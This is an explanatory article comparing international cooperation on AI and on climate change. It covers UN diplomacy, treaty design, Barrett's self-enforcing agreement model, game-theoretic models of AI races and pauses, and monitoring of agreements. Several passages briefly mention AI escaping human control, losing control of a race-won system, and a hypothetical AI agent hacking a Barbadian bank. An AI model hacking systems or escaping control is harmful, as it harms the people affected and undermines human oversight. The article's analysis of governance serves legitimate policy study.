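# International cooperation on AI and climate change: the roles of political will and foresight

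## What does it mean to say that cooperation on AI and climate cannot be left to chance?

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) and climate change is governments' joint effort to limit dangers that cross borders. Officials now often discuss the two subjects together, though they have little in common technically. António Guterres, UN Secretary-General until the end of December 2026, has named the climate crisis and the unchecked development of AI as two issues that need top priority from world leaders, according to United Nations University's *Aligning AI and Climate Governance*. Rapporteurs of the UN's advisory body on AI, writing in the Taipei Times (2024), said he knew that efforts to govern AI could fail, much as the first response to climate change had.

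People who say that cooperation on AI and climate cannot be left to chance mean that governments have to start cooperating early and on purpose. Cooperation might emerge as a by-product of trade or of each government's separate policy, or follow a disaster so large that nobody could resist cooperating, but they think none of these is reliable enough.

States already have a standing process for cooperating on climate. In 1992 they agreed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Its members meet every year as the Conference of the Parties (COP), the main vehicle for coordinating efforts against warming, according to 1news.az's *COP31 climate talks in Antalya collapse without agreement*. According to Tech Policy Press' *After Paris what future AI summits must learn from climate change*, governments needed 21 years of these meetings to reach the 2015 Paris Agreement. Under that agreement,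 each state sets its own emissions target. A separate scientific body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), assesses the evidence for governments.

AI diplomacy is younger than climate diplomacy and has no comparable central convention. Governments began a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. In 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which set up a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue between governments. Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate* recounts that the panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and that the dialogue opened in Geneva days later. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres, speaking in November at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, noted that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before joined any discussion on AI.

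### The argument and its disputed steps

Advocates seldom write the argument out in full. As a set of premises it runs roughly as follows.

1. Climate change and powerful AI cause harm that crosses borders.
2. No state can prevent that harm by acting alone.
3. Markets, and rivalry between states, do not supply the restraint that prevention needs.
4. Delay closes options: some harm becomes irreversible, or much more expensive to prevent, before everyone can see it.
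5. Conclusion: governments have to decide on joint action in advance.

In Bridgetown, Guterres based his case for cooperation on risks that cross borders, saying that "solutions must be as borderless as the risks we face" and that governments too often "are playing catch-up". Amandeep Singh Gill, his envoy for digital technologies, was more careful in an interview with Goldberg, published in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He called national action indispensable and said cooperation should make national approaches stronger and more compatible "without imposing a single model". Two policy specialists, Schive and Banin, make the most complete argument in *Why frontier technology governance is essential in an increasingly fragmented world*. They argue that without shared rules, companies and countries put speed and market dominance ahead of stability, that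 voluntary codes cannot replace global rules or agreed standards, and that "we cannot wait for a crisis to build cooperation". The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece on relations between Washington and Beijing, applies the same idea to diplomatic channels, which "should not be improvised".

The audience for such appeals has grown quickly. At the UN General Assembly of 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Mentioning AI in a speech takes little commitment, so the count is evidence of attention rather than agreement on any of the steps above.

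Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision behind it. The owner of a coal plant pays for the coal, while people on other continents bear part of the cost of the warming. With AI, the closest parallel is intrusions into computer systems in other countries. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked in Bridgetown whether a leading AI laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and she said yes. Requiring payment would make the laboratory bear the cost of the externality.

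Much of the harm from AI is local. Gill pointed out that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or an understanding of local context. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book on AI governance by Matthijs Maas, thinks that existing human rights norms and product liability law can deal with bias and ordinary product safety. He finds that red lines are missing at the global level, above all for AI that escapes human control. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* reports the view that talk of human extinction is exaggerated and that regulation could do more harm than good by holding back new firms. There is a fairly clear scientific consensus on climate but, as Chesterman says, none on AI. The premise is therefore secure for climate, but for AI it depends on the harm in question.

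**No state can prevent it alone.** This too is easier to show for climate change than for AI. All the recent growth in emissions has come from emerging and developing countries, according to The Irish Times' *The good and the bad of climate change policy* (2026), so cuts in rich countries would not be enough. Computing power for AI is far more concentrated. According to the Korea Times piece, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent. A government with a large share could do a great deal through domestic law. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin rights group AlgorithmWatch, draws that conclusion in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He says a global agreement takes years to negotiate, while the EU and the US government could restrain the leading developers now by enforcing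 European law and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable for damage.

Chesterman notes the usual reply, that companies tend to seek out permissive jurisdictions when one country tightens its rules. Spielkamp's remedy is also of little use to Barbados, which can enforce its own laws but hosts none of the companies concerned. Nearly every state is unable to prevent the harm alone, though this is debatable for one or two.

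**Markets and rivalry do not lead to restraint.** A stable climate is a public good: nobody can exclude others from it, and one person benefiting leaves no less for others. Markets provide too little of such goods because each party can benefit without contributing, which is known as free riding. Chesterman reports that Maas also allows for treating AI governance as a global public good, mainly in the form of common standards and limits on bad actors.

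The climate record partly supports the premise. In 2008 experts expected the cost of solar panels to fall by perhaps 25 to 40 percent by the 2020s, and it fell by more than 90 percent. The Irish Times article credits both human ingenuity and policy, notably Chinese investment in clean technology. Yet global emissions only stagnated in 2025, at a level far too high. Innovation made cutting emissions cheaper but did not by itself cut them enough. AI companies disagree about restraint. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. In September 2026 President Trump brought executives together to sign an accord that relies mainly on self-regulation. The Harvard International Review article notes that many Americans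 also fear tighter rules would give Chinese firms an advantage.

Delay removes options, and it has already removed one for climate. The UN Environment Programme now says that the chance of holding warming below 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot "is gone". Acting early is difficult because the costs of prevention come at once and the benefits much later, a problem Mark Carney named the "tragedy of the horizon" in 2015, when he was governor of the Bank of England.

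For AI the premise is harder to establish, because early action has drawbacks too. Chesterman cites David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma, in which a government can easily change course early in a technology's development but does not know what to aim at, and by the time it knows more, changing course is harder. As an example of acting too early, Chesterman gives the ground that American stem-cell research lost after a moratorium in 2001. His example of waiting too long is the two decades of inaction that preceded today's struggle over the harms of social media. The case for early action is strongest where the threat is already well defined, as it is with encryption. Fenter and Thomas point out in *Fusion energy to quantum computing* that governments must settle new encryption standards long before the most powerful quantum computers exist.

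A sceptic can accept all four premises and still expect nothing to come of them. Chesterman holds that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis", and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), expects a major crisis before any meaningful policy response unless governments act first. Chesterman also objects to the word "we", because explaining why "we" need global governance of AI does not explain why the states and companies that hold the power would create it. The four premises concern only the need. They give governments a reason to act in advance, but they are not a prediction that governments will do so.

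### The forms that joint action can take

The subject of these efforts is often called frontier technology. Fenter and Thomas use the term for fields that are moving from theory to prototypes and products, such as fusion energy, quantum computing, bioengineering and advanced AI. Frontier AI is a narrower term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Signing one usually commits a government to little. The state becomes bound by ratifying it, which can happen long after signing and which many constitutions allow only with parliament's consent. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more member states than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The United States signed, but by February 2025 the Senate had not approved the text, according to the Harvard International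 Review article. The UN climate treaty of 1992 is a framework convention, which sets out aims and institutions and leaves most of the detailed duties to later agreements. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes the same form for AI.

Binding texts create duties under international law, while non-binding texts state intentions. A single treaty can do both. The Paris Agreement legally requires states to submit increasingly strong emissions targets, but not to meet them. Most global texts on AI are entirely non-binding. On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks companies for mandatory testing before release and asks UN members to explore a new international institution. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global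 oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call creates no obligations, and the 22 leaders who had endorsed it at its launch did not include those of the United States or China. Only 11 governments have joined the Antalya AI Pledge, a voluntary text on AI's environmental impact, according to Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026). Chesterman thinks weak commitments have some value, because human rights norms developed largely from states beginning with shallow, very widely shared obligations.

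How states adopt a text matters as much as its legal force. Under the consensus rule, a text passes only if no state objects. Objections under this rule left COP31, the climate meeting in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, without an overall agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the EU, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected to a draft that did not explicitly mention fossil fuels. Duties from earlier meetings still stand. Chatham House warns that the same rule could reduce the result of UN talks on AI to the lowest common denominator.

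Agreements, institutions and habits of consultation on one subject may grow over time into what scholars call an international regime. The climate convention, the Paris Agreement and the yearly COPs form one. AI has a looser arrangement called a regime complex, in which several institutions with overlapping mandates govern one subject and none is in charge. Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes a patchwork of standards, resolutions and summits, each narrow in scope, closed to many countries or without means of enforcement.

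### Collaborative governance

Everything so far concerns agreements between states. Another body of research looks at what happens when governments share decisions with people outside government. Ansell and Gash (2008), in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice*, reviewed 137 cases and arrived at a strict definition. In collaborative governance, public bodies make or carry out public policy together with companies, citizens' groups or other non-state parties. Ansell and Gash set six conditions:

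- a public body starts the forum;
- non-state parties belong to it;
- those parties take part in the decisions themselves;
- the forum has a formal organisation and meets as a group;
- its members aim at consensus, even if they often fail to reach it;
- its subject is public policy or public management.

The condition about decisions excludes surveys and focus groups, because the public body only listens. An advisory committee counts if its advice is closely tied to the public body's decisions, but in practice it often is not.

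In cooperation between states, governments negotiate and accept duties that fall on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) similarly distinguishes AI institutions open only to sovereign states from arrangements that also include corporations and civil society. Usage varies, though, and the later framework of Emerson, Nabatchi and Balogh, whose abstract the Intersector Project reproduces, also covers cooperation between governments. The stricter sense is more useful here because it separates cooperation between states from arrangements that include other participants, and people can easily confuse the two at a summit where many groups are present.

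By that standard, most AI diplomacy is consultation. The Bridgetown summit brought together officials, technology leaders and civil society, but its organisers did not intend to negotiate formal rules there. The heads of AI companies addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, but they have no vote on it. In the Global Digital Compact, states committed to bring their laws on digital technology into line with international law, but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights.

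This matters more for AI than for most subjects because a few private firms decide what to build, how fast, and with which safeguards. A treaty reaches those firms only through the laws of the states that join it. Collaborative governance would give the firms a share in making the rules and real responsibility for the result, but they might bend the rules to suit themselves. Ansell and Gash found that its success depends partly on the balance of power and resources between the parties and on their history of conflict, both of which make collaboration between governments and AI companies awkward. Their cases are also mostly American, and many are local disputes over natural resources, so the lessons may not carry over to an agreement that needs both the United States and China.

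## Why do states that share a danger fail to act together?

An agreement on frontier AI would need at least the United States and China, and one on climate needs many more states. Each government needs its own reason to join and stay, because nobody can compel it to. In a study of environmental treaties, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization notes that an injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or bear the punishment. Treaties therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep the agreement and no outsider prefers to join.

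Acting together is difficult when states face a collective action problem, in which each does best by leaving the effort to others, though all would be better off if all contributed. A government can agree that the danger is real and that early action is cheaper, and still not contribute.

### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

The economist Scott Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a self-enforcing treaty can achieve very little when many countries share a resource. His models use smooth cost curves, but the reasoning is easier to follow in a simpler version where each country either cuts its pollution or doesn't.

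Suppose there are N identical countries. An emissions cut costs the country that makes it c and gives every country, including that one, a benefit b. The collective action problem arises when b is less than c and c is less than N times b. The world as a whole then gains from a cut, but the country that makes it loses, so no country cuts without a treaty.

In this model, an emissions cut costs the country making it c and benefits each country by b. If k countries sign a treaty and do what is best for them as a group, one member's cut is worth k times b to the group, so the members cut if k times b is at least c. A treaty with too few members to meet that condition changes nothing. The only stable treaty that has any effect is the one with the smallest k that meets the condition.

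In an example with 100 countries (N = 100), each cut gives every country a benefit of 1 (b = 1) and costs the country that makes it 2.5 (c = 2.5). Two signatories would not cut, because each cut would bring them only 2 in total, but three would, because each cut would bring them 3. Each of the three would then gain 0.5 (3 minus 2.5), while each of the 97 countries outside would gain 3 at no cost. If all 100 countries cut, each would gain 97.5.

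Each of the three signatories has a reason to stay, because if it left, the other two would stop cutting and it would lose its gain of 0.5. A fourth signatory would gain 4 minus 2.5, or 1.5, inside the treaty. If it left, the other three would still find it worthwhile to cut, so it would gain 3 without cutting. It would therefore leave, and so would a tenth or a fiftieth signatory. The members of a larger treaty cannot credibly threaten to stop cutting when one of them quits, because stopping would hurt them too. The treaty of three produces a total gain of 292.5 for the world, about 3 percent of the 9,750 that full cooperation would produce.

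In the model, large treaties form when countries have little to gain from full cooperation. If a cut costs 97.5 instead of 2.5, the treaty needs 98 members before they gain from cutting, so 98 countries sign, nearly all of them. Full cooperation would then give each country only 2.5. According to FAO, Barrett's analysis of smoother curves leads to the same general result: when many countries share a problem, a treaty attracts many signatories only if full cooperation would improve little on what they would do anyway. High membership is therefore weak evidence that a treaty works. About 150 countries signed the 1992 conventions on climate and biological diversity, and FAO asks whether those texts achieved full cooperation or merely wrote down what governments already intended.

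In FAO's worked example, taken from a 1992 working paper by Barrett, each further cut costs a country more than the last. The first cuts are cheap, so each of the ten countries cuts by 40 units even without a treaty. Three countries sign the treaty, but a fourth stays out because it would earn 6,200 outside and 5,600 inside. The treaty raises the world's net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

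The figure of three depends on the assumed cost and benefit curves. With other curves, the stable treaty can have no members, two, or every country. The model also assumes identical countries, each of which would rather be outside, so it does not explain which three would sign. In a second model, Barrett let countries interact repeatedly so that they could punish defectors over time, but he allowed only punishments that the others would not later prefer to negotiate away. He reached the same conclusion for large groups.

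One way to get states to act together is to reduce what they gain by staying out of a treaty. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade with non-members, and the economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate club that penalises them. Barrett warned that strong trade restrictions to protect the climate may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommended separate but linked agreements, for instance on individual gases.

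Cooperation is also easier when fewer countries are involved. In the example with b = 1 and c = 2.5, if there were only three countries, all three would sign and the treaty would achieve everything possible. In FAO's version, if there were only two countries, both would sign. By the figures in the Korea Times, the United States and China together hold about 90 percent of the world's computing capacity for AI, so in this respect cooperation looks more promising on AI than on climate.

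### Restraint or racing

A deal between two countries can still fail. Suppose each must choose between restraint and racing ahead without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are what a country gets from each choice in two versions of the game.

| A country's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if exploiting the other's restraint yields 4 | 4 | 1 |
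| Race, if exploiting the other's restraint yields 2 | 2 | 1 |

If racing while the other side restrains yields 4, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. In this prisoners' dilemma, both countries race and get 1 each, though mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. A penalty of 2 for racing would make restraint the better choice in every case, but there is nobody to impose it.

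When exploitation yields only 2, a country does best to match what it expects its rival to do. If the rival restrains with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice when p is above 50 percent. Writers on AI often call this version a trust dilemma. The more a country could gain by exploiting its rival, the more confident it must be that the rival will restrain. It would need to be about 91 percent sure if exploitation yielded 2.9, and about 33 percent sure if it yielded 1.

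Governments' beliefs about AI determine which game describes it. A government will see a prize worth 4 if it expects its engineers to keep control of a very powerful system and expects the first country with one to dominate the others. The prize shrinks if the government thinks that an uncontrolled system would harm its builder as much as its rival, that a lead would not bring lasting dominance, or that the rival would respond with force. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) takes this second view of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields. It argues that if the race is a trust dilemma and states are rational, a treaty would be unlikely to need enforcement. That follows only if both governments hold these beliefs and each knows that the other does. If one of them still sees a prize worth 4, it will race, and its rival then does better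 to race as well.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to work out where the change happens. In their model two states each pause or race towards superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the cost of losing control against it. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what the technology requires, their formulas produce these ranges:

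- if losing control costs less than about 1.6, both states race;
- if it costs between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma, and either joint racing or a joint pause can last;
- if it costs more than about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Restraint is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage. Cutting that advantage by 30 percent lowers the two limits to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that it would win by racing. When one state is well ahead, the model also allows an outcome in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the other state races to overtake it.

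Roussel and colleagues think that real conditions are moving towards the ranges in which a pause can last in their model. They point to open letters, polls, the Bletchley summit and new government institutes for AI safety. This is the weaker part of their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, because researchers and voters can be worried without the two governments that matter sharing their worry. President Trump's self-regulation accord suggests that there is little such worry in Washington. Two of the seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model is still useful because it shows how much a pause depends on the harm that each leadership expects from losing control, which nobody can measure.

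### What racing does to safety

Racing is usually a matter of degree, since a team can also move faster by testing less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models that choice with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety level. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, so a level of 0.8 carries a 20 percent risk of disaster.

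A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Lowering its safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, which matters more the greater the enmity between teams, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. These effects balance when the safety level equals the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity. If this is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where teams know their own capability or every team's. With a maximum capability of 2, so that capability can vary twice as much as safety, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

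| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk because losing hurts more. Adding teams usually raises it too, since a team with a small chance of winning has less to lose by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between rivals and merging their projects.

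More information about capabilities tends to raise the risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, because that is its only hope of winning. If every team knows every capability, a leader with a close rival lowers its own safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. The closer the rival, the lower the leader has to go. Teams that know no capabilities, including their own, have neither reason to cut safety. More information can sometimes lower the risk, though. With two teams, a maximum capability of 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when all capabilities are public.

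Two assumptions make this model pessimistic. First, when enmity is at its highest (e = 1), a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's success, whereas Roussel and colleagues allow losing control to be far worse than losing the race. Second, the teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use what they know about each other to compete but not to keep an agreement.

### When an agreement to hold back can last

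Rivals who can observe and respond to each other have more options. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, and when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race, or pace themselves by holding back until safety research catches up.

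Firms that keep pace with safety research give up some growth. Suppose that racing together would raise their profits by 4 percent a year and that safety research moves at half their top speed. Pacing would lower their growth by 2 percentage points, so pacing together is better for both if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to more than 2 percent a year. Even then, they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing can last when the risk is low, while at high risk racing breaks down and pacing holds. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier but never rules out racing completely.

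Secrecy does harm in this model because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it releases them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. Information about a rival is useful here because the firms have a bargain to protect and time to respond to a breach. Armstrong and colleagues found what looks like the opposite because they considered a different situation, in which competitors can use the information only to race harder. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although they built the model for firms that care about a disaster only because it ends their profits.

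In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two countries that each choose between restraint and racing. A country gets 3.2 for exploiting the other's restraint, 2.5 for joint restraint, 1.0 for joint racing and 0.6 for being exploited, so this is a prisoners' dilemma. Gan adds monitoring, which both countries pay for. If monitoring catches a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of a joint race. Cheating is no better on average than restraint if the chance of getting caught is at least 32 percent. For the first game in the table above, where exploitation yields 4, the chance must be at least one in three.

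Monitoring that is far from perfect can still make it rational for countries to keep an agreement, but that doesn't make the agreement safe. At a 32 percent detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would escape detection 68 percent of the time.

The clock in Gan's title is the growth of computing power, which continues during a pause. In Gan's example, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader when the agreement starts, but only 5.7 months two years later. This leaves less and less time to detect and answer a breach, so the countries have to pay for more monitoring. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. By comparison, Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the two countries pause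 for five years.

This problem is worse when the follower has as much computing power as the leader. It would then catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan's dates depend on assumptions, and Gan accepts that no evidence guides the value placed on survival or strategic control. The more robust finding is that an agreement that makes sense when states sign it can later stop making sense, even if they all comply.

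*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simpler test of stability, based on how much the first country to break an agreement would improve its chances of winning the race. The smaller the gain, the more stable the agreement. A member could suddenly break an agreement that relies on verification, but if checks happen almost in real time, that country may have only hours to gain a decisive lead.

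Even in Gan's model, where monitoring can support an agreement, joint racing remains a stable outcome because countries that expect a race still have good reason to race. Monitoring helps two countries keep to restraint when they already expect it of each other. Economists have also used laboratory experiments on shared risk to study how cooperation depends on expectations.

### Winners and losers at home

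All these models treat a state as a single player with one set of interests. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that this misses what drives climate politics. They see the main conflict as one within countries, between those who gain from climate policy and those who lose, such as coal companies and their workers. In their view, a government acts when the winners are strong enough at home, more or less regardless of what other governments do.

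Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites to test the free-riding theory. If the theory is right, they think, governments should make their own policies depend on those of others, and should do little unless a treaty restrains free riders. They found weak support for this in many important cases. Governments adopted climate policies whatever others did, with or without such a treaty. They add that milder versions of the theory fit the record no better than domestic conflict does, because both would produce the same behaviour.

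Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) challenged the argument in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*. The dispute is largely about whether models of collective action predict that countries copy their neighbours and do nothing without a treaty. Barrett's ten-country example suggests that the models need not predict either. A country outside the treaty cuts by 40 units whether two or nine others have signed, and would cut by the same amount with no treaty. It is still free riding, because the amount that would be best for everyone is 400. Evidence that governments act alone therefore counts against the idea that no country acts without a treaty, but they could all still be doing too little.

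Researchers disagree about how free riding should make one country's efforts respond to another's. Melnick, a political scientist at New York University, starts from the view that efforts should move in opposite directions, since one country's cuts reduce another's need to act. He also challenges this view, but the prediction he tests is nearly the reverse of the one that Aklin and Mildenberger tested. A theory that different scholars connect with matching, opposite and independent behaviour is difficult to refute. This lends some support to Aklin and Mildenberger's 2023 reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, which restates their original complaint that the evidence is missing. The burden of proof should lie at least partly with those who say that free riding is the main obstacle.

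The two explanations can also be parts of one process. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, traces states' failure to cooperate to fossil fuel producers. The costs of action are concentrated on these producers, so they either pass those costs on to consumers or lobby to block the policy. When this happens in enough countries, it looks as if each government has decided to free ride. A treaty aimed only at free riding would not stop the lobbying. Governments might do more by compensating the losers or building up industries that profit from the change.

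Restraint on AI would also create winners and losers within each country. AI companies already disagree about a slowdown, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms. Roussel and colleagues accept that their model leaves out these domestic conflicts, and that a governing party facing an election every four years may put short-term advantage before the country's long-term interest. Whether a government values winning the race at 4 or 2 therefore depends partly on who has persuaded it, and inspecting foreign data centres cannot remove that domestic influence.

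## How similar are AI and climate change as problems of cooperation?

Free riding can hold back action on both AI and climate change, but what an agreement could achieve also depends on factors the basic models leave out, such as how quickly the danger grows and whether armed forces want the technology. The table compares the two problems on eight dimensions. Its last column is a judgement about which problem states would find it easier to cooperate on, other things being equal.

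| Dimension | Climate change | Frontier AI | Easier for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nearly every state, billions of emitters | A few companies, mostly in two countries | AI |
| Speed | Decades | Months | Climate |
| Agreement on the harm | Common units, broad scientific consensus | No common unit, experts far apart | Climate |
| Gains from restraint | Mostly go to other countries and later generations | Also go to the builder, if it fears losing control | AI, if leaders share that fear |
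| Military value | Low | High | Climate |
| Substitutes | Clean energy, increasingly cheap | None for the most capable models | Climate |
| Reversibility | Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | Nobody can recall a model once others have copied it | Neither |
| Role of companies | Many producers, some of them state-owned | A few private firms take the main decisions | Unclear |

### Actors and time

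The best reason to expect more from AI diplomacy than from climate diplomacy is that AI involves fewer actors. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of AI laboratories and "a dozen or two states that matter, at least for now". China and the United States hold most of the world's computing capacity for AI but emit less than half of the world's carbon dioxide.

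*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the opposite view, that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change. Both views can be right, because few firms can build a frontier model but almost anyone can use one, and harm can start at either stage. An agreement on misuse would therefore need many more members than one on how companies train models. The number of builders may also grow. The campaigner quotes researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who warn that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as more developers appear.

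AI diplomacy has much less time than climate diplomacy had. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries, entered into force 13 years later, in 2005. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete with an 80 percent success rate.

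Climate negotiators took 32 months to get from their first COP, in Berlin in 1995, to the text of the Kyoto Protocol. In 32 months, task length would grow about 30-fold at METR's slower rate and about 200-fold at the British institute's rate. These figures are a rough guide at best. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly in software, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. But even at a third of the British institute's rate, task length would grow nearly sixfold in 32 months, before any parliament had voted on the text.

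### Harm, gain and military value

Climate negotiators can argue about tonnes of carbon dioxide and degrees of warming, but AI negotiators would first have to agree on what to measure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from each of 18 of 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030 if current practice continues. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A government could accept the survey's result and still doubt the larger danger, because one severe cyberattack might cost $100 billion.

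Researchers also disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Roussel and colleagues cite data on more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51.4 percent of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on the scale the paper models. In *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Peter Katzenstein treats climate and AI as more alike, writing that "we just don't know" the consequences of humanity's effects on its surroundings. This is reasonable for the distant future, but a climate treaty can work with less foresight because governments know which gases to cut.

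Restraint on AI also means giving up something that many people want. Some hope AI will help cure cancer, and as the campaigner points out, nobody claimed that fossil fuels would. People want fossil fuels for energy, which they can get in other ways. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, attributed the weak record on greenhouse gases partly to the high cost of clean alternatives. The price of solar panels has since fallen steeply, and China now makes over 80 percent of them, so cutting emissions now supports an industry that some countries want to lead. A smaller or more specialised AI model can do some of a frontier model's work, but it would not satisfy a government that fears falling behind in capability.

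Helping a rival with safety is also riskier than helping it cut emissions. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn that some safety measures also make AI systems more capable. A country loses little security if its rival installs better solar panels, but if it shares a method that makes AI more reliable, it may also make the rival's military systems more useful.

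Military value can make a technology harder to regulate internationally, as talks on autonomous weapons show. A group of government experts has met every year since 2017 and made halting progress. According to Chesterman, states that were more able to deploy such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, the United States and China will be the least willing to accept limits. The pattern may be weaker for AI because most of its uses are civilian, but a government cannot easily limit a general-purpose model's military uses without limiting the model itself.

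In one respect the incentives are better for AI than for climate change, because a country that avoids losing control of an AI system protects itself as well as others. As the race models showed, this incentive helps only if the country's leaders believe they could lose control.

Both problems can cause permanent harm. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that others have made of the model's weights, the numbers set in training that make it work. Compliance is easier to undo with AI. Some climate policies become cheaper to keep than to abandon, so a country that has replaced its coal plants with solar farms has little reason to go back. An AI developer that pauses keeps its chips and engineers and can restart, so an AI agreement has to keep giving its members a reason to comply.

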